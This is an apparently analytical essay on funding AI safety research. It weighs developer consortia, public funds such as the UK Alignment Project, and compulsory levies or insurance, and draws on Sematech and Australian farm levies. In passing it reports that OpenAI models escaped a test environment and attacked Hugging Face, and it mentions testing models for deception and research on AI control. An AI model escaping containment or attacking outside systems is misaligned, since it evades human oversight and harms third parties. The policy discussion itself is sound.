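Research on stopping an AI model from helping with a biological attack is probably like pollution control, because few customers choose a model for that protection. Research on stopping attackers from hijacking an AI agent is less like pollution control, since businesses will pay for an agent they can trust. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), calls research on managing AI's risks an "area of mutual interest" for rival companies and countries, at least where it doesn't touch sensitive intellectual property. Its contributors include staff of several frontier developers. The Consensus supports rivals sharing information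 and working together, but adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Funding new research doesn't make developers use the methods that already exist.

### What developers would bring

The first practical argument is access to models and computing. A university can hire good researchers with a grant, but it can't buy an unreleased model, and it would struggle to pay for the computing that frontier research needs. Companies have both, but they have less reason to spend years on a question that may lead nowhere. Matthew Marge, a programme manager at the US Defense Department's research agency DARPA, argued in NSF's announcement of a joint programme that some risky research needs both companies' scale and universities' depth, and that neither group can easily do it alone.

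Shared work can also avoid duplication, such as three developers each building the same test for the same danger. Katz and Ordover point out that even companies that keep their own laboratories can divide up the topics, so that the industry tries a wider range of ideas. Some duplication is worth funding in safety research, though, because two teams independently failing to break a safeguard is better evidence than one team's failure. A single programme can also back the wrong approach, leaving nobody working on the right one.

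Supporters also expect a consortium to be fast, because an agency can keep adding projects under a single other transaction agreement. That speed is useful when models change every few months. But agreeing on the research can still be slow, and a dispute over priorities delayed Sematech's federal money in 1988.

All of this depends on rivals being willing to work together without giving away their secrets. Five Japanese computer makers, including Fujitsu, NEC and Toshiba, worried about giving away theirs in 1976, when they joined a government-sponsored project to catch up with IBM in chip technology. The government lent them about $150m interest-free, to be repaid from any profits on the technology, and they contributed a similar amount. Katz and Ordover describe how the companies ranked the research by how far it was from a product. New joint laboratories did the work furthest from a product,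 and each company designed its own chips.

Katz and Ordover found no evidence that the companies tried to free-ride. The companies expected to work together again, and the ministry in charge could shut them out of later projects. Frontier developers could divide safety research in the same way, working jointly on methods for testing models while each kept its training data and product plans to itself. The Japanese project is commonly regarded as a success, although some economists think it sped up existing work more than it produced breakthroughs. American companies had also already shown which technical goals to aim for, an advantage that AI safety researchers lack.

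### Kraprayoon's proposal

Jam Kraprayoon, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, turned these arguments into a plan for the US government. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in June 2025, proposes a research consortium of government, AI companies and universities. DARPA would lead it jointly with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research.

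Kraprayoon picks three subjects and explains why companies would do too little on each:

- **Unexpected abilities and behaviour in larger models.** Understanding them takes expensive basic research that earns little money soon.
- **Protection of AI hardware and model weights from foreign governments.** The work would probably take years, and companies may fail to coordinate on it without a clear sign that someone will buy the result.
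- **Harm that arises when many AI agents interact.** It may be unclear who is legally responsible, so no single company has much reason to prevent it.

Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, government-funded researchers would work on problems the companies face when deploying their models. The companies would also see new security and reliability methods early, get a share of the intellectual property, and split the costs and risks with others. Kraprayoon thinks this would attract them because they need better security to sell to large businesses and regulated industries.

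Under the proposed split of intellectual property, companies would keep full commercial rights to the results, and the government would have unlimited rights to use them for its own purposes. For example, a defence agency could protect its AI systems with a method from the consortium, and a member company could sell a product based on the same method. Kraprayoon suggests a patent pool if the parties can't agree on a consortium contract. In a patent pool, one agreement gives companies access to all the patents it covers.

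The consortium would use other transaction agreements. Kraprayoon argues that agencies could start without a new law, though on a smaller scale than he would like, by moving 5 to 10 per cent of their existing AI research funds to these subjects. He would add a fellowship for young researchers, some of whom would run small, fast grants. The fellowship and its grants would cost about $40m a year. He also recommends prizes, and advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a technology if someone develops it.

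Much of what companies would gain from this plan is other people's work rather than cash. That makes the plan easier to defend than direct payments to the industry, but it is in tension with Kraprayoon's case for public money. He wants the government to fund what the market neglects, and he accepts that companies will fix the failures that drive customers away. Yet he would attract companies by having public researchers work on their deployment problems, many of which customers already pay them to solve. The consortium's managers would have to keep that work from using up too much of the budget.

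The split of rights could also limit the spillovers that justify a subsidy. Kraprayoon's terms give rights to the members and the government, so small developers outside the consortium would need the members to publish the result or sell them a licence.

### AI Forge

A year later, in June 2026, the two agencies Kraprayoon had named, DARPA and NSF, worked with CAISI to present AI Forge, a research forum on AI for national security. DARPA (2026) says the forum includes universities, frontier AI companies, and defence and security officials, and is meant to give university researchers access to the largest models and the computing to study them. This is similar to what Kraprayoon proposed, but the similarity doesn't show that the agencies took the idea from him.

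According to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, eight frontier AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from defence and intelligence agencies helped define the research problems. GovSignals' page for applicants, *AI Forge*, gives the number of challenges as 15. They cover interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), control, and resistance to attack, all central to AI safety research. The first round of applications has closed.

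Universities lead the projects AI Forge funds, so it isn't a developers' consortium. Its intellectual property terms also look more open than Kraprayoon's. Granted AI, a commercial website about grants, quotes the organisers as expecting participants to share results, preferably under open-source licences.

This is mixed news for supporters of the consortium route. It shows that developers will help public agencies plan safety research, as supporters predicted. But if the companies also supply the models and computing, the government will have got much of what it wanted from them while giving the research money to universities. Helping to write a list of problems takes a company little effort, so a better test of the companies' cooperation will be how much access they give the university teams to models and computing.

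### Why subsidise rich companies?

The largest developers could pay for a $20m project many times over, but supporters reply that this doesn't give them a reason to. In the $20m example, the three developers would be spending $20m to gain $15m, and a rich company would turn that down just as a poor one would.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because a developer that has grown, with more customers and a higher valuation, would also lose more in a serious accident. If each developer's gain from the result rose from $5m to $7m, the three would gain $21m together and could fund the $20m project themselves. Research that needed a subsidy when the developers were small may not need one now, so the case for subsidizing each project has to be based on what they currently stand to gain from it.

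Computing is a better example of something even rich companies are short of. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats a developer's chips as a limited stock to divide between customers, safety research and making models more capable. Extra computing for safety then has to come from one of the other two uses. Gan cites Anthropic's statement that its demand for computing has historically exceeded its supply. A safety project can therefore reduce a developer's sales or slow its progress on capabilities, even if the developer has plenty of cash.

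A modest subsidy would do little about that, because it could compensate a developer for some lost sales but wouldn't create more chips. Gan also reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing went to purposes other than serving paying customers. That developer could do more safety research without taking computing capacity from its customers if it were willing to develop new models more slowly.

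Supporters can make a stronger argument from what the government gets for its money. In the $20m case, $5m of public money brings in $15m from the developers, and the government can refuse to pay until they have committed their share. It can also set conditions that developers might not accept without funding, such as publishing the results or letting outside researchers use their models. A tax credit for each company's own safety research would do much less to spread the results. Katz and Ordover make that criticism of research subsidies in general, and warn that companies may relabel ordinary work to collect them. After the United States introduced a research tax credit in 1981, the research spending that companies reported on their tax forms grew much faster than the spending reported in a business survey.

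Relabelling would be easy in AI because, as Trout observes, safety work is hard to separate from work on product quality. A consortium offers some protection, since members who share the costs have reason to object if one of them charges its product development to the joint budget, though much less reason if they all want the same product work done.

None of this explains why taxpayers should cover the missing $5m when the law could make the developers do it. Trout would require developers to insure against catastrophes, possibly through an insurer they owned together, which would have its own reasons to fund shared safety research. Supporters of a subsidy can answer that it would be quicker. Kraprayoon's consortium could start small under powers American agencies already have, while a legal duty to pay or insure would need legislation, which the developers might well oppose.

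## The case for keeping public research money out of developers' hands

Some critics would rather fund government institutes, universities and independent non-profits. They worry that a developers' consortium might avoid the research the public most needs, in which case its ability to start quickly would be of little use.

### Findings a developer would rather not have

Some safety research, such as protecting agents from hijackers, also helps sell the product. But if a developer tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a bad result could delay the release and frighten customers. That is why the $6m study in the earlier example would cost the government $12m if the developers did it.

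Even generous payment doesn't guarantee a thorough search for dangerous abilities. When testers report that a model lacks one, readers can't easily tell whether the ability is absent or the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out. A tester who would like to find nothing can stop early without lying. Research on other industries has found that sponsors' interests influence findings, and they could easily influence safety testing in the same way.

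Developers sometimes act on unwelcome results. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a larger government institute, cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that couldn't rule out the model advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic responded by adding safeguards. Critics would answer that the public shouldn't have to rely on a company to decide which results are worrying and which safeguards are enough.

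Governments aren't neutral either. Ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country may not welcome a finding that embarrasses one of those companies, and the American testing centre has reportedly stopped publishing its research. The argument for keeping public money from developers therefore supports funding several independent bodies more than it supports giving all the money to one government institute.

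### Expertise that stays outside

A government also needs people who can check a developer's claim that its model is safe. If it funds a consortium, much of the experience goes to the members' staff, including those on loan who later return to their employers. The UK's AI Security Institute has instead recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These staff can test models, advise ministers and judge grant applications.

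Some of this expertise will end up at the companies. A researcher who learns the subject on a public grant may join a developer a year later, and the developer will have paid nothing for the training. The public still keeps the published work, and some of the researchers stay to teach others. But a public institute that can't pay competitive salaries may spend much of its budget training replacements for the researchers who leave.

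### Questions no developer needs answered

OpenAI has made some of the critics' arguments itself. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the field needs outsiders to do conceptual and theoretical work that may not fit any company's plans. It also calls for research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working, and acknowledges that companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research. OpenAI was announcing a donation to outside researchers, so it had reason to praise their work, but no obvious reason to play down its own advantages.

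For such questions, the financial argument for a consortium largely disappears. In the earlier $20m example, $5m of public money brought in $15m from developers who wanted the result. If they don't want it, the government has to cover the whole cost and gets no money in return for letting companies choose the projects.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, shows how a government can take developers' money for a research programme without letting them run it. The project funds research on alignment and on keeping AI systems under human control, with backing from other governments, companies, charities and investors.

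The fund started with over £15m and reached £27m in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6m, about a fifth of the total. Amazon Web Services promised up to £5m in cloud computing credits at the launch, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Canada's AI Safety Institute offered up to $1m for Canadian research through CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation.

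Anthropic and Microsoft also support the fund, but the announcements don't give the amounts that they or the British government contributed. If the £27m includes Amazon's credits at their full value, Amazon and OpenAI together supplied almost 40 per cent of it. The companies' total share could be larger, so the fund is better described as a mixed fund under public control than as public funding.

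More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Applicants first sent a short outline, which the institute's researchers assessed for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to do the work. The researchers shortlisted 101 proposals. Each shortlisted team then worked with one of them for three or four weeks to improve its plan and budget.

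In the final stage, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a separate panel reviewed the full proposals. It excluded the researchers who had helped to write them, so that nobody could lobby for a favourite. A selection board then made the decisions. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that it funded 60 projects in eight countries. About one application in thirteen succeeded, and the average award was around £450,000 if the whole £27m went to these projects.

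OpenAI says its money didn't influence the selection and only paid for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved. The timetable supports this, since the institute planned to tell applicants the outcome in November 2025, three months before OpenAI's contribution became public.

The written rules allow funders more influence than OpenAI says it used. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria", but doesn't explain how much those scores count. Funders other than the British government can also set their own grant terms, according to the institute's *How to apply*. Any limits on publication depend on the project and its funder. A company can't choose the winners of the whole fund, but it could push for a project it likes, and perhaps attach conditions to one it pays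 for. A government copying this model would do well to ban both practices.

The rules also limit how much public money could go back to developers. Under British subsidy law, an applicant that sells goods or services may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in small public grants over three financial years. Some of the private backers instead offer start-ups investment in exchange for shares.

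Developers also have some informal influence. Seven outside advisers help the UK AI Security Institute guide the fund's direction. One, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted. The institute listed another, Sydney Levine, as a researcher at Google DeepMind. Ties to independent bodies also create conflicts of interest. A third adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the grants. The institute's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest, and the advisers have no stated role in choosing grants, but the field is so small that it would be hard to find seven experts without ties like these.

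Developers have limited commercial reason to do some kinds of research, such as LawZero's project. LawZero is designing a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it shouldn't pursue goals of its own. Frontier developers, by contrast, are competing to sell agents that can do more on a user's behalf.

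Two other projects bring in people from outside computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could shape an AI system's behaviour, including what happens if its designers deliberately make it forget things. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They hope this will make it easier to predict and steer what the model becomes. Their work may also make training faster, which developers would certainly want, so a publicly controlled fund can still support commercially useful research.

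The fund's weakness is its short time horizon. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly, and six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. That suits quick experiments or theoretical work, but O'Brien and colleagues found that several important areas probably need larger, multi-year programmes. The institute had planned a second round for the summer of 2026. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, later told applicants that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Universities can't easily build permanent research groups on such short and uncertain funding.

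### Proposals for federal money

The American proposal for a National Center would put more of the work inside government. The Federation of American Scientists, which also published Kraprayoon's consortium plan, calls the new body "CAISI+" because it would grow out of the existing centre. It would have three jobs:

- test frontier models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception;
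- warn the President and the National Security Council directly about severe threats from AI;
- do and fund research on alignment, control and security.

Under the proposal, the centre would cost an estimated $155m to $275m to set up and $67m to $155m a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. The lowest annual figure is almost seven times what CAISI had in mid-2025. But it isn't extravagant by British standards, since the AI Security Institute's estimated annual budget is towards the bottom of the proposed range.

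Congress would authorise the centre for five years, with an independent review after three. Congress would also receive annual reports, though these wouldn't necessarily make the research public. Under the proposal, partnerships with technology companies could cover some of the costs. That would save money, but a testing centre partly funded by those companies would lose some of the independence that justifies having one.

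Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by Aaron Dorshow, makes a broader case for federal funding. Dorshow wrote it after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He argues that companies neglect the research needed to prevent such incidents because they are racing one another and because the research is unusually hard. Engineers can't fix a model by finding and correcting a faulty line of code, as they can with ordinary software. Methods for understanding what happens inside a model explain only part of its behaviour, and defences against attacks still fail.

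Dorshow thinks charities are too small to close the gap and wants Congress to start by passing the Reliable AI Research Act. He points to the Human Genome Project and to the National Institutes of Health, whose funding he says increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment.

Much of this argument supports a consortium equally well, because it concerns why the market fails, not who should receive the money. It favours outsiders mainly because companies would keep racing each other inside a consortium. Biotechnology is also likely to be a more favourable case than AI safety. Drug companies had a strong incentive to use public researchers' discoveries because they could sell them, whereas a developer may ignore a safety method that slows down a release.

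RAND, an American research institute, has examined whether a much larger programme would be worth the money. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026) describes the study as a break-even analysis of a major national investment in trustworthy AI, under various assumptions about risks, benefits and costs. A break-even analysis calculates how much good a programme would have to do to justify its cost.

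Suppose, using round numbers that aren't RAND's, that a programme costs $10bn and might help to prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. It breaks even if it lowers the chance of that disaster by one percentage point, or by a tenth of a point if the disaster would cost $10 trillion. People who disagree about how likely the disaster is may still agree that research could lower the risk by that much. The calculation is the same whoever does the research, so it supports choosing universities over a consortium only if someone can show that universities reduce the risk more for each dollar.

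Public agencies don't automatically put their money into safety, either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* examined a random sample of 100 award summaries a year from the National Science Foundation's computer science directorate between 2018 and 2022. It estimated that only 10 to 15 per cent of the directorate's AI money went to work mainly on trustworthy AI, a category that includes fairness and privacy as well as safety. Robustness and safety received about 6 per cent, and interpretability about 2 per cent. The estimates are rough because analysts sorted the grants by hand from short descriptions, and the grants predate the recent growth of interest in AI safety. But they suggest that a government funding universities instead of developers would have to reserve money for safety research.

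### Getting access without giving up control

The main objection to funding outsiders is that they can't study AI systems without access to them. When the Alignment Project began, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that some researchers doubted voluntary coalitions could keep up while private companies had most of the access to the strongest systems.

How serious this is depends on the research. Bergemann and Morris can do much of their theoretical work without a frontier model. Someone studying how a released model behaves can usually pay to use it, and the Alignment Project can offer credits for that. Testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation, and examining its internals may require a copy of the weights.

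Hosting those weights securely would be the hard part for a public centre. The National Center proposal cites an estimate that a testing cluster would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models. But the cluster would have to withstand attempts by foreign governments to steal the weights, and the proposal warns that existing data centres aren't secure enough. Without a secure cluster, the centre's tests would be severely limited.

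Critics of funding research through consortia reply that companies can supply access and computing without choosing the projects. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250m over five years to AI safety researchers in Britain, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*. The work involves Imperial College and two programmes, BOLD and SOFAIR, led by Oxford and University College London. It will cover the safety of AI agents, the security of open models and defences against real-world threats.

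The pledge averages $50m a year, more than the whole Alignment Project at about $36m. It provides computing, not grants, so the universities will still need money for salaries. British cloud companies are to provide the computing, but Nvidia hasn't settled which ones or on what terms. Because Nvidia sells chips to the whole industry, a bad result for one model would hurt it less than it would hurt that model's developer. Nvidia would still lose business if safety concerns slowed AI generally.

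More computing power would let academics run larger experiments on open models, but it wouldn't give them access to unreleased models at OpenAI or Anthropic. The AI Security Institute says it has priority access to top models, so a public body can get more access than most universities without paying developers to do the research. But if a developer can withdraw its cooperation after a damaging study, the institute has a reason to be careful about what it studies next, even with no company representative on its selection board.

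A legal right of access would remove that pressure. The National Center proposal asks only that the White House examine whether existing laws could secure access for safety tests, and tell Congress where new powers might be necessary. Passing a new law could take years, so the consortium's supporters could still argue that it would be faster. In the meantime, a government could pay developers for access alone and let a public panel choose the studies and the researchers.

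## The case for making developers pay

If the state funded outside researchers, taxpayers would still pay. A third group of critics argues that the companies that create a risk should pay for the research on it, and that the state should require them to do so while contributing little or no money.

One argument for making developers pay is that the price of AI should include the cost of making it safe. When taxpayers fund the research that makes a product safe, the product sells for less than it costs society, and people use more of it than they would at its full price. If developers are charged instead, they pass most of the cost on to the people who use AI. American gas customers paid for the Gas Research Institute in a similar way, through a surcharge approved by federal regulators.

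The developers can also afford it. A charge of 0.4 per cent on Anthropic's operating expenses alone would raise about $50m a year.

### Three developers and a $9m project

Take the three developers from the earlier example, each of which would gain $5m from a safety result, and suppose the research costs $9m.

| Who pays | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each developer that leaves |
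|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $3m | $2m | None leave |
| Two | $4.5m | $0.5m | $5m |
| One | $9m | Loss of $4m | $5m |
| Nobody | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, as there is no result |

A developer that leaves gains $5m instead of $2m, as long as the other two go ahead. If two leave, the third would lose $4m by paying alone, so nobody does the research.

Under a levy, each developer owes $3m whatever the others do. All three end up $2m better off, and the government pays only the cost of collection. The developers should welcome the levy because it forces them into a deal that each wants but can't trust the others to keep.

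A levy can also pay for research that the developers wouldn't choose even as a group. If the project costs $20m, each of the three developers owes about $6.7m for a result worth $5m to it. Together they lose $5m, while the public gains $10m. In the earlier example, a subsidy covered that $5m. The levy funds the same research, but the developers bear the loss instead of taxpayers. They would presumably fight this levy, so its prospects depend heavily on whether the law requires their consent.

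### Industry boards with a compulsory levy

The economist Paul Romer (1993), in *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards*, designed a levy that does ask for it. His plan was meant for any industry and has six steps:

1. A group of companies petitions the US commerce secretary, arguing that their industry needs something that no company would fund alone.
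2. The secretary holds a public hearing and decides whether the need is genuine.
3. The whole industry votes on a tax, such as 1 per cent of sales. The law sets the majority required, which could be a share of total sales, a share of the companies, or both.
4. If the vote passes, every company must pay, including those that voted against. The law caps the rate at around 2 per cent of sales.
5. The money goes to private, non-profit boards, and each company chooses which board gets its share. A company with $200m in sales owes $2m, and might give half to a board for university research and half to one that develops better equipment. If it likes none of the boards, it can start another.
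6. The industry votes again at set intervals and can abolish the tax.

The boards could fund only work that benefits the whole industry, and would have to make their activities public. They couldn't lobby or pass money back to the companies, so they couldn't fund research in a member's own laboratory. Foreign companies would vote and pay the tax on what they sold in the United States.

Romer wanted to combine a government's power to make everyone share a cost with companies' knowledge of which practical problems matter. Politicians tend to choose projects that suit their own districts, and companies won't share the cost if they can avoid it. He let companies choose between boards so that a complacent board would lose its income.

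The plan also avoids a weakness of ordinary consortia. Romer points out that a voluntary joint venture can't both stop free-riding and give its results away, because companies join to get something that outsiders don't. When every company has to pay, the results can be free to all. This is an advantage for safety research, which protects more people when every developer can use it.

Romer took most of the design from American farming. Under a 1937 law, growers of a crop can ask for a "marketing order", which usually takes effect if two-thirds of them, or the growers of two-thirds of the output, vote for it. When Romer wrote, about three-quarters of these orders raised money for research, development and promotion. Each order has a single board, however, so nobody had tested the competition between boards in his design.

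When Romer presented the plan, another economist, Linda Cohen, defended the compulsion, arguing that voluntary research bodies work well only in farming and in regulated or monopolistic industries. Southern California Edison, a large power company, had left its industry's research institute as competition grew because it no longer wanted to share its technology. Romer had found a successful voluntary body, CableLabs, which collected two cents a month per subscriber from cable companies serving 85 per cent of American subscribers. But most cable companies at the time faced little local competition, so CableLabs fits Cohen's rule. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, which makes them more like the power company.

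Zvi Griliches saw that companies could still free-ride through their choice of board. A small company might give its share to a board that suited its own tastes and leave the important research to the others. In the example above, the levy raises $3m from each of the three developers for the $9m project. If one of them sends its $3m to a board working on a problem in its own products, the other two have only $6m and the project stalls.

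Michael Katz thought the government would be more involved than Romer expected, since somebody has to decide which companies belong to the industry. That would be awkward in AI, where a bank that adapts an open model for its own staff is arguably a developer, and a company that gives its model away has no sales of it to tax.

The vote also limits which research the plan can fund. Developers would have good reason to approve a levy for the $9m project and to reject one for the $20m project, although society would gain from both. They would have even less reason to tax themselves for a study that might show their models aren't ready for release.

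### What Australia's farm levies show

Australian farmers have paid compulsory research levies for decades. The money from each industry goes to a rural research and development corporation, which commissions research for that industry. Some of the corporations are public bodies, and others are industry-owned companies. The companies receive the money under a statutory funding agreement, a contract with the government that limits how they may spend it and requires them to account for it.

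Unlike in Romer's proposal, the Australian government matches the levy dollar for dollar, up to 0.5 per cent of the value of the industry's output. By 2011 industry and government together were investing about A$490m a year, according to *Rural research and development corporations* (2011), the report of the Productivity Commission's official inquiry into the scheme.

The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, liked the basic model. It thought joint funding kept public money away from research of little practical value and helped farmers adopt the results sooner. But it thought the government was paying too much, because farmers had sound financial reasons to fund much of the research themselves.

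The Productivity Commission's *Submission to the Rural Research and Development Council* (2011) tests public funding by whether it leads to research that would not otherwise happen, because public money that only replaces private money still leaves the public with the costs of raising the tax. The draft report had concluded that the extra research from the government's contribution "has most probably been modest".

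The Productivity Commission also found that the match gave farmers no reason to increase their levies over time. In an industry whose output is worth A$1bn, for example, the match stops at A$5m. Once the levy raises that much, the government doesn't match any further money from farmers.

The Commission recommended halving the cap over ten years and adding 20 cents for each levy dollar above it. In the example, the government would match the first A$2.5m in full and add A$0.5m for the rest, a total of A$3m instead of A$5m. To keep total spending at A$10m, farmers would have to raise their levy by a third, to about A$6.7m, and the dispute is mainly about whether they would.

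Thomson and Webster (2010), in *Submission to Productivity Commission review of Rural Research and Development Corporations*, argued that the Commission's draft offered very little evidence that they would. The draft had reported that without the match, research would go ahead "with narrower coverage and/or at a slower rate", which suggests that less research would be done. It had also warned that a large, sudden cut might prompt farmers to reduce their own contributions. Thomson and Webster added that the better international studies generally reject the idea that subsidies simply replace private spending. They overstate the Commission's position, though, by treating "modest" as if it meant none.

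The corporations' council, CRRDC (2010), replied that many economic studies had found large benefits from rural research. Those studies don't settle the matter, because farmers might have paid for such valuable research themselves. The agricultural economist John Mullen called the draft proposal a risky experiment and put the loss of federal support at A$75m a year, according to Charles Sturt University's *Productivity Commission threatens rural research*.

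This disagreement was never tested, because the government refused to lower the cap. Beef Central, a farming news site, reported that the government thought a cut would reduce the total amount of research. An earlier draft study by the Commission had also found only a weak rationale for the level of public funding in some of the corporations. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry disputed that finding. The Commission of Audit, a later review of government finances, again proposed halving the cap, according to the consultancy Swanson Reed.

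If the reviews are right, the public money added to the compulsory levy probably achieved little, because the levy had already dealt with free-riding. That supports the case for making AI developers pay. But the finding concerns research that farmers wanted. The Productivity Commission also found that the scheme served broader needs poorly, and it proposed a new government-funded body for research with wider benefits. A good deal of AI safety research belongs in that category.

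### An insurer that the developers own

Under a levy, somebody has to decide in advance how much research to fund. An insurer would have its own reason to work that out, because it pays for the losses. Trout proposes a rule requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. He wants the rule to produce one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, owned by its customers. The rule would ban pure captives, which are insurers that a single company sets up to cover itself.

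The insurer could charge riskier developers more, leave them to bear the first part of any loss, inspect their work, and refuse to cover those that ignored its standards. It could also fund safety research and share the results. A mutual insurer that covered all the leading developers would benefit from a discovery no matter which of them used it, so it wouldn't need to worry about free-riding among them.

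Suppose each of the three developers gains its $5m from the research through lower insurance claims. The mutual spends $9m to save $15m, and each developer pays its share through its premiums. If the courts also make developers pay for harm to the public, the public's $10m gain becomes a saving for the mutual. The mutual then has reason to fund the $20m project, because it would save $25m, even though the developers would have voted against a levy for that project.

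An insurer's incentive to prevent harm from AI depends on developers being held liable for that harm. If a victim can't show which model caused the harm, the insurer pays nothing and has less reason to prevent it. The insurer also has no financial reason to reduce damage above the limit of its policies, and the worst disasters that AI researchers worry about would exceed any limit an insurer could offer.

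Insurers have a mixed record in other industries. Trout collects cases in which they funded safety research and enforced safety codes, and others in which they charged too little to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information. Insurance can also make a company more careless, because somebody else pays for its mistakes. A single mutual wouldn't have to undercut competitors, but it would answer to the developers it was supposed to inspect. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so his employer could gain from such a law, although he says it didn't fund the research.

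### Audits and fines

A regulator can also raise safety spending by making unsafe products more expensive to sell. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this with a mathematical model of one AI provider and several competing businesses that use its language model. For example, a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty.

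The provider first decides how much safety training to do, and then bargains with each business over the fee. Each business can add safety training of its own before deciding how much to sell. If it adds any, the total amount of safety data behind its chatbot is

*k* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here *b* is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and λ is the price of each unit of safety data. *A* measures how strongly the business's profits depend on its costs, and β measures how quickly accidents decline as the data grows. A fine raises *b*, while a subsidy lowers λ. If β is 1, doubling *b* or halving λ increases the safety data by about 41 per cent. In this model a fine and a subsidy can produce the same improvement in safety, but the business pays the fine and taxpayers fund the subsidy.

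An audit can set a minimum level of safety. If the businesses have to meet it, the rule has an effect only if the minimum is higher than what they would have done anyway. If the provider has to meet it, the businesses may do less training themselves, but the total doesn't fall. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak safety rules could reduce investment.

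The results also give a reason for some public spending. The provider may do too little safety training because the fees don't reflect all the benefits to the businesses. A subsidy to the provider could correct this, and Tsoy suggests that the regulator could raise part of the money through a tax on the companies involved, much like a levy.

The model has serious limits as a guide to frontier AI. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. Safety investment in the model mostly means collecting more training data, and there is only one provider, so it has no rivals to share a discovery with. The results support using fines to make products safer, but they are little help in deciding how to fund research for a whole industry. Fines could even discourage sharing, since a developer that found a cheaper way to avoid them might keep it secret.

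### Small developers, slower adoption and control of the research

A levy in proportion to sales isn't obviously unfair to small companies, though critics worry that levies favour large ones. At 1 per cent, a developer with sales of $50m owes $500,000 and one with $10bn owes $100m. The greater danger is that large companies will design the levy to suit themselves, which Romer considered perhaps the biggest risk in his own plan. His example is a steelworkers' union that wanted a $5 charge on every ton of steel to cover pensions and health care at the big old steel companies. Their newer, more efficient competitors would have had to pay it too.

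Romer relied on the choice of boards to protect newcomers, who could set up their own. A law on AI could also exempt the first part of each company's sales, or require a majority of companies as well as a majority of sales. Compulsory insurance is harder to make fair. If one mutual provides all the cover and its owners turn a new competitor away, that competitor can't legally operate. The law would have to make the mutual accept newcomers at a price that reflected their risk, which nobody has much experience of pricing. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI avoids this problem by leaving membership voluntary, but this also means it can't stop free-riding.

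Making developers pay could also slow the adoption of AI. Tsoy finds that strict safety rules reduce profits and could lead businesses to give up AI or the provider to leave the market. A levy of 1 per cent would probably have a much smaller effect. The levy's form also matters, because in the model a fee for each unit of use makes businesses use less AI, whereas a flat subscription doesn't. A flat annual levy would have the same advantage, but it would burden small developers most. Slower adoption may also be less of a loss than it appears, because the model's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

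The last objection is that companies forced to pay for research may still choose which research to fund. Romer intended them to, and Australian farmers' corporations largely do. As a compromise for Australia, Thomson and Webster suggested reserving part of each corporation's budget for research that mostly benefits people outside the industry. They thought the meat industry was unusually well placed to judge how to cut its own emissions, though whether it would spend money on this depended on its goals. AI developers are in a similar position with the dangers of their own models.

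A government could also collect the levy and let a public body choose the research. The drug industry is a partial precedent. Romer describes how drug companies persuaded the American drug regulator, the FDA, to raise the fees it charged them so that it could hire more people to review new medicines. The FDA still decided which medicines to approve. But the companies wanted quicker decisions in return, because they couldn't sell a drug without approval. A government has nothing similar to offer AI developers, so it would probably have to impose the levy against their wishes.

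## Does the subsidy add research or replace it?

A government can pay developers to do research instead of imposing a levy on them, but it then has to ask how much of that research they would have done anyway. Australia's experience with farm levies doesn't answer this, because the government kept matching the levies, so no one could observe how much research farmers would have funded without the match. Economists have come closer to an answer in the chip industry by comparing companies that joined the Sematech consortium with companies that didn't.

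### Sematech's public money

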